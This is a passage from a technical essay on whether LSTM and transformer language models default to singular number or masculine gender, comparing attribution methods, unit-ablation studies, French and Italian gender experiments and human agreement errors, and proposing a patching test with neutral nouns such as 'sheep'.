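| Method | Attention weights | Divisor in layer normalisation | Feed-forward activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jin and colleagues | Whole | Whole for short phrases | Average effect over sampled contexts |
| CD-T | Divided by a softmax of the inside scores | No printed rule | No printed rule |
| DePass | Whole | Whole | Divided in proportion to a softmax |
| RelP | Whole | Whole | Slope held constant, gated products split equally |

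Neither Hong and colleagues nor Rezaei Jafari and colleagues included CD-T in their comparisons, so the main support for fixed weights is the argument about content and gates, along with the odd results the alternative gives in simple examples.

### Finding the constants

Finding a default requires not only crediting words or components but also separately accounting for what the model would predict without evidence from the words. CD-T is worse for this than the LSTM method, because its rule for intercepts leaves no part that could serve as INTERCEPT\*.

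CD-T could also hide a default because it merges the two parts wherever they have opposite signs, setting one to zero and giving the sum to the other. Hsu and colleagues do this to keep the calculation stable. Suppose that, in some entry, the subject contributes 1 towards the plural and the rest of the model contributes 1.5 towards the singular. After merging, the remaining 0.5 towards the singular is assigned entirely to either the rest of the model or the subject itself. Such opposite signs would arise when a plural subject works against a singular default.

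DePass can handle any number of parts, so an analyst could reserve one for constants, but it is hard to decide what belongs in it. GPT-2 has intercepts in most of its layers and adds a learned vector for each position, regardless of the word there. Hong and colleagues' equations for Llama-type models contain no intercepts. In such models, a preference present in every text would have to come from the input, perhaps from the marker that opens each text, which DePass scores like any other word.

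The closest transformer equivalent of INTERCEPT\* would group the opening marker, the position vectors and any intercepts into one part and keep the true attention weights. It would then subtract that part's contribution to *greets* from its contribution to *greet*. A negative result after both singular and plural subjects would suggest a singular default. The result would still depend on the words, because they determine how much attention the opening marker receives, just as the words in an LSTM's input change how much its gate intercepts matter.

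## Looking for the default by other means

A default should also be detectable by methods that don't depend on how an analyst divides credit for a prediction. When the evidence in a sentence is weak or conflicting, the network should err more often toward the default. Some of its units may signal only the non-default category. If a researcher removes what the network has stored about the subject, its predictions should revert to the default.

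### What errors can reveal

Errors are the easiest of these traces to collect, but they are surprisingly hard to interpret. Suppose a network gives *greets* a lead of $d$ over *greet* unless it reads a plural noun. A plural subject lowers the lead by 4, a plural attractor lowers it by 2, and singular nouns change nothing. This network has a singular default in the strictest sense. It chooses *greets* whenever the lead is positive:

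| Default lead $d$ | SS | SP | PS | PP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | 2.5 | 0.5 | −1.5 | −3.5 |
| 3.5 | 3.5 | 1.5 | −0.5 | −2.5 |

With a default of 2.5, the network comes closest to an error on SP sentences, where it would wrongly choose the plural. With a default of 3.5, it comes closest on PS sentences, where it would wrongly choose the singular. A network with a singular default can therefore err in either direction, depending on whether the default is larger or smaller than half the combined effect of the two plural nouns.

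A network without a singular default can also produce the first row exactly. Suppose a singular subject adds 2 to the lead of *greets* and a plural one subtracts 2, the attractor adds or subtracts 1, and *greets* starts 0.5 behind. This network would choose the plural if it had no evidence about number, yet its leads in all four conditions are the same as those of the network with a singular default. To tell the two apart, a researcher has to test them on nouns that carry no number or look inside the networks.

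### Removing number units from the English LSTM

Lakretz and colleagues ablated units in the same English LSTM that Jumelet and colleagues decomposed. They found a singular unit, 988, separate from the plural unit, 776, which already counted against a simple default. Their results for other sentence types complicate the picture further. This table shows the percentage of the time that the network chooses the singular verb, calculated from their accuracies. A dash means that accuracy fell by less than 10 points.

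| Sentence | Condition | Full network | Without plural unit | Without singular unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *The boy openly and deliberately* | S | 98.7 | – | 82.0 |
| *The boys openly and deliberately* | P | 0.7 | 20.8 | – |
| *The boy near the car* | SS | 99.2 | – | – |
| *The boy near the cars* | SP | 87.2 | – | 54.2 |
| *The boys near the car* | PS | 8.0 | 52.0 | – |
| *The boys near the cars* | PP | 1.0 | 21.7 | – |
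| *The boys near Pat* | PS | 31.1 | 60.1 | – |

The two rows with matching nouns are evidence for a singular default. Without its plural unit, the network chooses a singular verb after *The boys near the cars* 21.7% of the time, although nothing in the sentence is singular. Removing the singular unit lowers accuracy much less on *The boy near the car*.

Linzen and colleagues' natural sentences show the same imbalance. Removing the plural unit lowers accuracy from 93.9% to 75.3%, while removing the singular unit lowers it by less than 10 points. If about a third of the subjects are plural, as in the full Wikipedia collection, and removing the plural unit lowers accuracy only on those sentences, the network then gets more than half of them wrong.

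The first row is evidence against a simple default. *The boy openly and deliberately* contains no plural noun, so a network that defaulted to the singular would not need a singular unit there. But without unit 988, the network chooses the plural 18% of the time.

Part of that 18% may be a side effect. Lakretz and colleagues found that activity in the singular or plural unit tends to close the other's input gate and clear its memory. Removing the singular unit may therefore make the plural unit respond to weak cues that normally don't affect it. Even so, the English network seems to combine a tendency towards the singular with stored evidence for it, as the pruned predictions also suggested.

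### Twenty Italian networks

English is poorly suited to this question because the plural *greet* is also the infinitive. Italian has separate forms: *conosce* (knows), *conoscono* (know) and *conoscere* (to know). Partly for this reason, Lakretz, Hupkes and colleagues (2020) chose Italian for *Mechanisms for Handling Nested Dependencies in Neural-Network Language Models and Humans*. They used the Italian LSTM of Gulordava and colleagues and trained 19 more on the same text, changing only the random starting weights.

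For each network, they ranked all 1,300 units by how much accuracy fell when they set each one alone to zero. They then removed the highest-ranked units together, increasing the number from one to ten. On PS sentences, average accuracy fell to chance with only two units removed and eventually to about 10%, which means the damaged networks were choosing the singular about nine times out of ten.

In all 20 networks, accuracy was higher on SP sentences than on PS sentences, however many units Lakretz and colleagues removed. If the networks had just started to follow the nearest noun, the attractor, which is singular in PS sentences and plural in SP sentences, accuracy should have fallen equally on both. They conclude that every network had developed a singular default, with a small mechanism for long-distance agreement that mostly handles plural subjects.

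But setting a unit to zero doesn't always make it neutral. In the original Italian network, the leading unit is negative after singular subjects and positive after plural ones, so zero lies between the two. In other networks, the leading unit responds to only one number. If it responds to the plural, zero is close to its normal state after a singular subject, so setting it to zero makes the network behave as if the subject were singular. Of the 19 networks whose leading unit worked as expected, seven had one that takes opposite signs for singular and plural. Their shift towards the singular when that unit is set to zero is better evidence of a default, because zero doesn't represent the singular in these networks.

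The intact English network does better on PS than on SP sentences, while the intact Italian ones do better on SP. Both results fit a singular default, as the invented leads of 2.5 and 3.5 illustrate. The English lead may be smaller because *greet* has other uses, which raise its score.

Accuracy below chance doesn't always indicate a default, either. In *the son that the girl near the fathers loves avoids*, the verb *loves* belongs to *girl*. When the two subjects differed in number, the original Italian network usually got this inner verb wrong, because its number unit was still holding the number of *son*. Lakretz and colleagues also asked 61 Italian students to spot wrong verbs in such sentences. Like the network, the students found the inner verb harder than the outer one, but their accuracy stayed narrowly above chance.

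### Gender in Italian and French

The Italian networks had no default for gender. Lakretz and colleagues tested sentences like *il ragazzo accanto alla donna è basso* (the boy next to the woman is short), where the adjective must be masculine. After they removed three units, average accuracy was 56% for masculine subjects with a feminine attractor and 52% for feminine subjects with a masculine attractor. A strong masculine default would have kept accuracy high for the masculine subjects and pushed it well below 50% for the feminine ones.

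The results for French differ, at least in part. Sukumaran, Houghton and Kazanina (2022), in *Do LSTMs See Gender?*, trained an LSTM of the same design on French Wikipedia and tested it on phrases like *la robe avec le sac est bleue* (the dress with the bag is blue). The singular articles *la* and *le* reveal a noun's gender, but the plural *les* does not. With an attractor of the other gender and the same number, accuracy on adjectives was 91% in the singular and 86% in the plural. For verbs, it was 97% and 92%.

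The network makes more mistakes without a gender cue from the article. But the example phrases all have a feminine subject and a masculine attractor, and the scores are not split by the subject's gender, so a wrong masculine adjective could come from the attractor as easily as from a default.

A later experiment gets closer to the question. In *Investigating grammatical abstraction in language models using few-shot learning*, Sukumaran, Houghton and Kazanina (2024) taught new nouns to a French LSTM and a small transformer. They made each noun by averaging the vectors of two similar words of opposite gender, such as *bague* (ring, feminine) and *bracelet* (masculine). One to ten example sentences then showed the noun's gender, and a single training step adjusted only the word vectors. The test used a different kind of agreement from the examples.

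These are the LSTM's accuracies after one example, in percent:

| Example shows gender through | Test word | Masculine nouns | Feminine nouns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article (*le/la*) | Adjective | 96.5 | 82.4 |
| Article (*le/la*) | Participle | 97.5 | 90.6 |
| Adjective | Relative pronoun (*lequel/laquelle*) | 94.9 | 94.3 |
| Participle | Relative pronoun (*lequel/laquelle*) | 92.5 | 95.6 |

The first two rows show a clear masculine bias, but the third shows none and in the fourth it is slightly reversed. These figures don't support the claim in the 2024 study's discussion that there is a masculine bias across all four contexts. Since the bias appears with adjectives and participles but not with relative pronouns, it may come partly from how the model scores the test words and not from how it represents nouns.

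The models were also worse at familiar feminine nouns than at masculine ones, by 4.4 percentage points for the LSTM and 4.2 for the transformer. The 20 masculine and 20 feminine nouns were about equally common in the training text, so the nouns' own frequency can't explain the gap. Sukumaran and colleagues suggest that French may have more masculine nouns overall, and that people often leave off feminine endings in casual use.

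Twenty-five French speakers given a similar task also showed a masculine bias, but with different test words from the LSTM. With adjectives and participles, where the LSTM was biased, the speakers averaged above 75% accuracy. With relative pronouns, where the LSTM had no masculine bias, their accuracy on feminine nouns was close to chance. Because the two biases appear with different words, they are weak evidence that the LSTM and the speakers favour the masculine for the same reason.

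The invented nouns could have tested the default directly, because averaging a masculine and a feminine vector gives fairly balanced evidence about gender before any learning. But the experiment used ten nouns that the LSTM initially treated as feminine and ten that it treated as masculine. Because these equal numbers were chosen in advance, the nouns' starting genders can't show which gender the model defaults to.

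None of this rules out a masculine default for English pronouns. *He* and *she* usually refer to people, and *he* was much more common than *she* in the training text. French and Italian adjectives also agree with nouns for things like dresses and bags, so a model could well have a masculine default for English pronouns but not for French or Italian adjectives.

### Why plural nouns mislead people more

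Psychologists studied a possible singular default long before LSTM language models existed. In *Broken Agreement*, Bock and Miller (1991) had 40 English speakers listen to the beginning of a sentence, such as *The bridge to the islands*, then repeat and complete it. The speakers produced 50 wrong verbs after a singular subject with a plural attractor, but only seven after a plural subject with a singular attractor. When the two nouns had the same number, the speakers made two errors with singular nouns and four with plural ones.

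This imbalance makes it unlikely that speakers just mistook the nearer noun for the subject, since singular and plural attractors would then have caused about as many errors as each other. The meaning of the phrase didn't explain the imbalance either. Phrases like *the picture on the postcards*, which refers to many copies of a picture, led to almost the same number of errors as phrases like *the bridge to the islands*, which refers to one bridge. A second experiment with 64 speakers found that nouns for living things were no more misleading than nouns for objects.

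Eberhard (1993), in *The Specification of Grammatical Number in English*, explains the imbalance by treating the singular as the unmarked form. On this account, *islands* carries an explicit plural feature, while *bridge* carries no number feature. Speakers use a plural verb when they find a plural feature and a singular verb by default. Plural attractors therefore cause more errors than singular ones, because speakers can mistake an attractor's plural feature for the subject's. Eberhard's four experiments on elicited errors supported this distinction.

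Here a singular default leads to more *plural* errors, whereas in the damaged Italian networks it led to more singular ones. Both groups of researchers infer a default, but from opposite errors. Lakretz and colleagues call the connection between the two an interesting topic for future work and don't claim that the networks reproduce the human effect.

Error rates make the comparison with the English LSTM easier. Kandel, Wyatt and Phillips (2024), in *Number Attraction in Pronoun Production*, collected figures from earlier experiments, including one with American speakers by Bock and colleagues. Here are those speakers next to the LSTM, which reads up to the verb in each sentence:

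| | Wrong verb, SP | Wrong verb, PS |
|---|---|---|
| American speakers | 16% | 1% |
| English LSTM, *The boy near the cars* | 12.8% | 8.0% |
| English LSTM, *The boy near the cars kindly* | 8.8% | 0.8% |

The LSTM errs in the same direction as people, and with an adverb before the verb the imbalance is almost as large as theirs. The resemblance may be a coincidence specific to English, because psychologists have reported the same human pattern in Italian, where the networks tend to err in the opposite direction. If the English LSTM's plural errors come partly from the frequency of *greet*, it resembles English speakers for a reason that has little to do with unmarked singular nouns.

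Frequency may also affect agreement in people. Haskell, Thornton and MacDonald (2010), in *Experience and grammatical agreement*, argue that speakers' agreement is shaped by statistical learning from the language they have encountered. This doesn't rule out an unmarked singular, but it makes one less necessary as an explanation.

The human effect also depends on the task. In *Agreement attraction error and timing profiles in continuous speech*, participants described simple scenes instead of completing a phrase they had heard. Singular and plural attractors interfered to a comparable degree, both in the laboratory and online. Speakers also slowed down before correct verbs in the sentences that tended to cause errors. These results are hard to reconcile with the idea that singular nouns have no number feature that could interfere.

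For pronouns, the older experiments mostly found the same imbalance as for verbs. The American speakers said *themselves* instead of a singular pronoun in 20% of SP sentences, and made the reverse error in 5% of PS sentences. When Kandel and colleagues had people describe scenes instead, attractors still affected the number of pronouns, but less than they had affected verbs in a similar task.

People, too, process gender differently from number. *Number and Grammatical Gender Attraction in Spanish Pronouns* reports larger attraction effects for number than for gender, and it found the familiar imbalance between values only for number, between singular and plural. The Italian LSTMs showed a broadly similar split, with a default for number but none for gender.

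Part of the difficulty is that "unmarked" can mean that a form is more frequent, that it has no ending, or that speakers use it in sentences without a real subject. *Gender Agreement Attraction in Russian* points out that these criteria conflict for Russian gender, and that comparing singular and plural alone can't show which property matters. English verbs have the same problem, since the plural *greet* has no ending and is more frequent than the singular *greets*. A singular default for verbs therefore can't be a default to the simpler or more common form, but it could still reflect a default in the nouns.

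### Causal studies of transformers

Researchers have looked for agreement mechanisms in transformers mainly by intervening on the models. In *Causal Analysis of Syntactic Agreement Mechanisms in Neural Language Models*, Finlayson, Shieber and colleagues (2021) used causal mediation analysis, which estimates how much of an input's effect on the output passes through a particular neuron. They found two mechanisms for verb agreement, depending on the structure of the sentence. The models used similar neurons for sentences with similar structures, and larger models did not always prefer the correct verb more strongly.

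A transformer could therefore have a default in only one of these mechanisms. But *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) reports that the units used for different kinds of agreement overlap in large language models. If subject-verb agreement shares units with, say, agreement between *this* and its noun, a bias towards the singular might appear in both.

Finding the units responsible for agreement isn't enough to find a default. A typical intervention replaces activity from *The boy* with activity from *The boys* and measures the change in the model's verb prediction. Suppose the lead of *greets* over *greet* drops from 2 to −2. There might be no default, with the singular subject contributing 2 and the plural −2, or there might be a default of 2, with the singular contributing nothing and the plural −4. Because both give a change of 4, the experiment needs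 a third subject, neither singular nor plural, to distinguish them.

Small transformers also provide some evidence against a general singular default, since the Pythia models that Michaelov and Arnett examined defaulted to the more common verb form early in training. The models scored better later on, but that doesn't show what the finished models would do without evidence of number.

For gender, the small French transformer behaved much like the LSTM. After a few examples with articles, it reached 98.0% for masculine nouns and 88.6% for feminine ones, but it had no such bias when the test word was a relative pronoun. A possible sign of a default is that training on a new feminine noun noticeably changed the vector of the masculine article *le*, even when *le* was not in the examples, but had much less effect on the feminine *la*.

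This may mean that the model predicted *le* where the examples had another word. The input and output layers share their vectors, so correcting a wrong prediction during training also changes the vector of the predicted word. Predicting *le* in those places would itself be a masculine preference, but the size of a vector's change doesn't show how often the model chooses the masculine.

Sukumaran and colleagues cite work from 2020 that traced gender bias in transformers to a group of attention heads. That work and the later experiments on GPT-2 suggest that researchers can locate gendered behaviour in a transformer. But a model that is more likely to use *he* for a doctor and *she* for a nurse has stereotypes in both directions, which doesn't show a masculine default. Testing for that default requires text that leaves people's gender open.

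### Repeating the 2019 test on a transformer

The 2019 experiments tested verbs only with singular and plural subjects, and pronouns only with male, female or stereotyped nouns. A repeat should add neutral contexts, because a default is the number or gender a model predicts when the context doesn't favour one.

English has a few nouns that make this easy for number. Bock and Miller mention *salmon*, which has the same form in *This salmon is huge* and *These salmon are huge*. *Sheep*, *deer* and *aircraft* work the same way, so a researcher can change the number without changing the noun:

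| Subject | Example |
|---|---|
| Singular | *This sheep near the deer* |
| Plural | *These sheep near the deer* |
| Neutral | *The sheep near the deer* |

*The deer* can also be singular or plural, so this set contains no attractor. Replacing it with *the car* or *the cars* gives the other six combinations. The verbs should include *is* and *are* as well as pairs like *sees* and *see*. The singular is more common in the first pair, while the plural is probably more common in the second. A model with a real singular default should favor the singular verb in both pairs, whereas one that falls back on word frequency should favor the more common form in each.

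*The sheep* may not be perfectly neutral, because it could have appeared mostly as a plural in the training data. One check is to use the French experiment's method and average the vectors of *boy* and *boys*. This artificial noun has a different weakness, since it never appeared in training, so agreement between the two tests would be reassuring.

For pronouns, the neutral nouns could be *neighbour*, *guest* and *person*. *The neighbour thanked the guest, because* gives no direct evidence of gender. The full set would combine male, female and neutral nouns in both positions, with some verbs that suggest the pronoun refers to the subject and others that suggest it refers to the object. The researcher should record the probability of *they* along with those of *he* and *she*. If *they* is much more likely than either, a small preference for *he* over *she* has little practical effect.

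The first measurement needs only the model's ordinary output. Let $g$ be the average lead of the singular verb over the plural one, $z_{\textit{sees}} - z_{\textit{see}}$, for singular (S), plural (P) and neutral (N) subjects. A positive $g_N$ means that the model defaults to the singular. To find out whether singular subjects add anything to that default, compare $g_N$ with the other two:

$$
r = \frac{g_N - \tfrac{1}{2}(g_S + g_P)}{\tfrac{1}{2}(g_S - g_P)}
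$$

If a neutral subject has the same effect as a singular one, $r$ is 1, and singular subjects add no evidence. If its effect is halfway between those of singular and plural subjects, $r$ is 0. With a neutral attractor that adds nothing, the two imaginary networks that made identical errors would score 1 and 0. For pronouns, the same formula works with *he* in place of the singular and *she* in place of the plural.

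Suppose the leads are 3 for singular subjects, −3 for plural ones and 1 for neutral ones. Then $r$ is 0.33. This model would have a singular default, but singular subjects would still raise the lead by 2. The 2019 results suggest something like this for the LSTM, and that network would be worth testing first. Running the neutral sentences on it would test the singular default without relying on the decomposition.

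For each sentence, the researcher then decomposes the lead into the subject's contribution and that of the constants, such as the opening marker, position vectors and intercepts. True attention weights are better for the main result, with CD-T's divided weights as a check. The researcher should report any output-layer intercept separately and give all contributions as raw differences between the two verbs, not as percentages of their logits.

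Activation patching then uses the same sentences, replacing the activations at *These sheep* with those at *The sheep* without patching the rest of the sentence. Both phrases have the same number of words, so their positions line up. Patching both words before the first layer is the same as changing the text. Patching them at later layers shows whether information about the subject's number has already moved to other positions.

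*Fine-Grained Analysis of Shared Syntactic Mechanisms in Language Models* (2026) uses patching partly because it requires no additional training. Causal methods that require training can overfit, giving results that don't hold for new kinds of sentences. Patching doesn't remove this risk entirely, because a researcher can still pick the layer that gives the most attractive result. Some verbs and at least one sentence structure should therefore stay out of the analysis until the choice of layer is final.

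Patching plural and singular subjects with neutral ones has four main possible outcomes:

| Neutral sentence | Patching a plural subject | Patching a singular subject | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singular | Verb becomes singular | Almost no change | Singular is only a default |
| Singular | Verb becomes singular | Singular lead shrinks | Default plus evidence from singular nouns |
| No clear preference | Plural lead disappears | Singular lead disappears | No default |
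| More common form | Verb becomes the more common form | Verb becomes the more common form | Fallback on frequency |

The decomposition should predict the size of these changes. If it assigns −3 to *These sheep* and 0.5 to *The sheep*, replacing the first with the second should raise the singular verb's lead by about 3.5. Correlating the predicted and measured changes across sentences tests this, but their average ratio matters too, because the correlation can be high even when the predicted sizes are wrong.

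The constants need a separate intervention. The researcher can subtract an output intercept directly, as in the LSTM. For the opening marker, the researcher could remove the values that attention heads read from it while keeping the attention weights fixed. If the singular then loses its lead in neutral sentences but the model still predicts ordinary text well, the marker probably helps to produce the default. If all the model's predictions get worse, the experiment provides little evidence about number.

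Finally, the test should cover several training runs of the same model. The 20 Italian LSTMs all had a singular default, but they didn't all store number in the same way, so details found in a single transformer might not hold for others. If we find a default with the decomposition but not with the neutral sentences, the results from the neutral sentences should count for more, because they measure what the model predicts.
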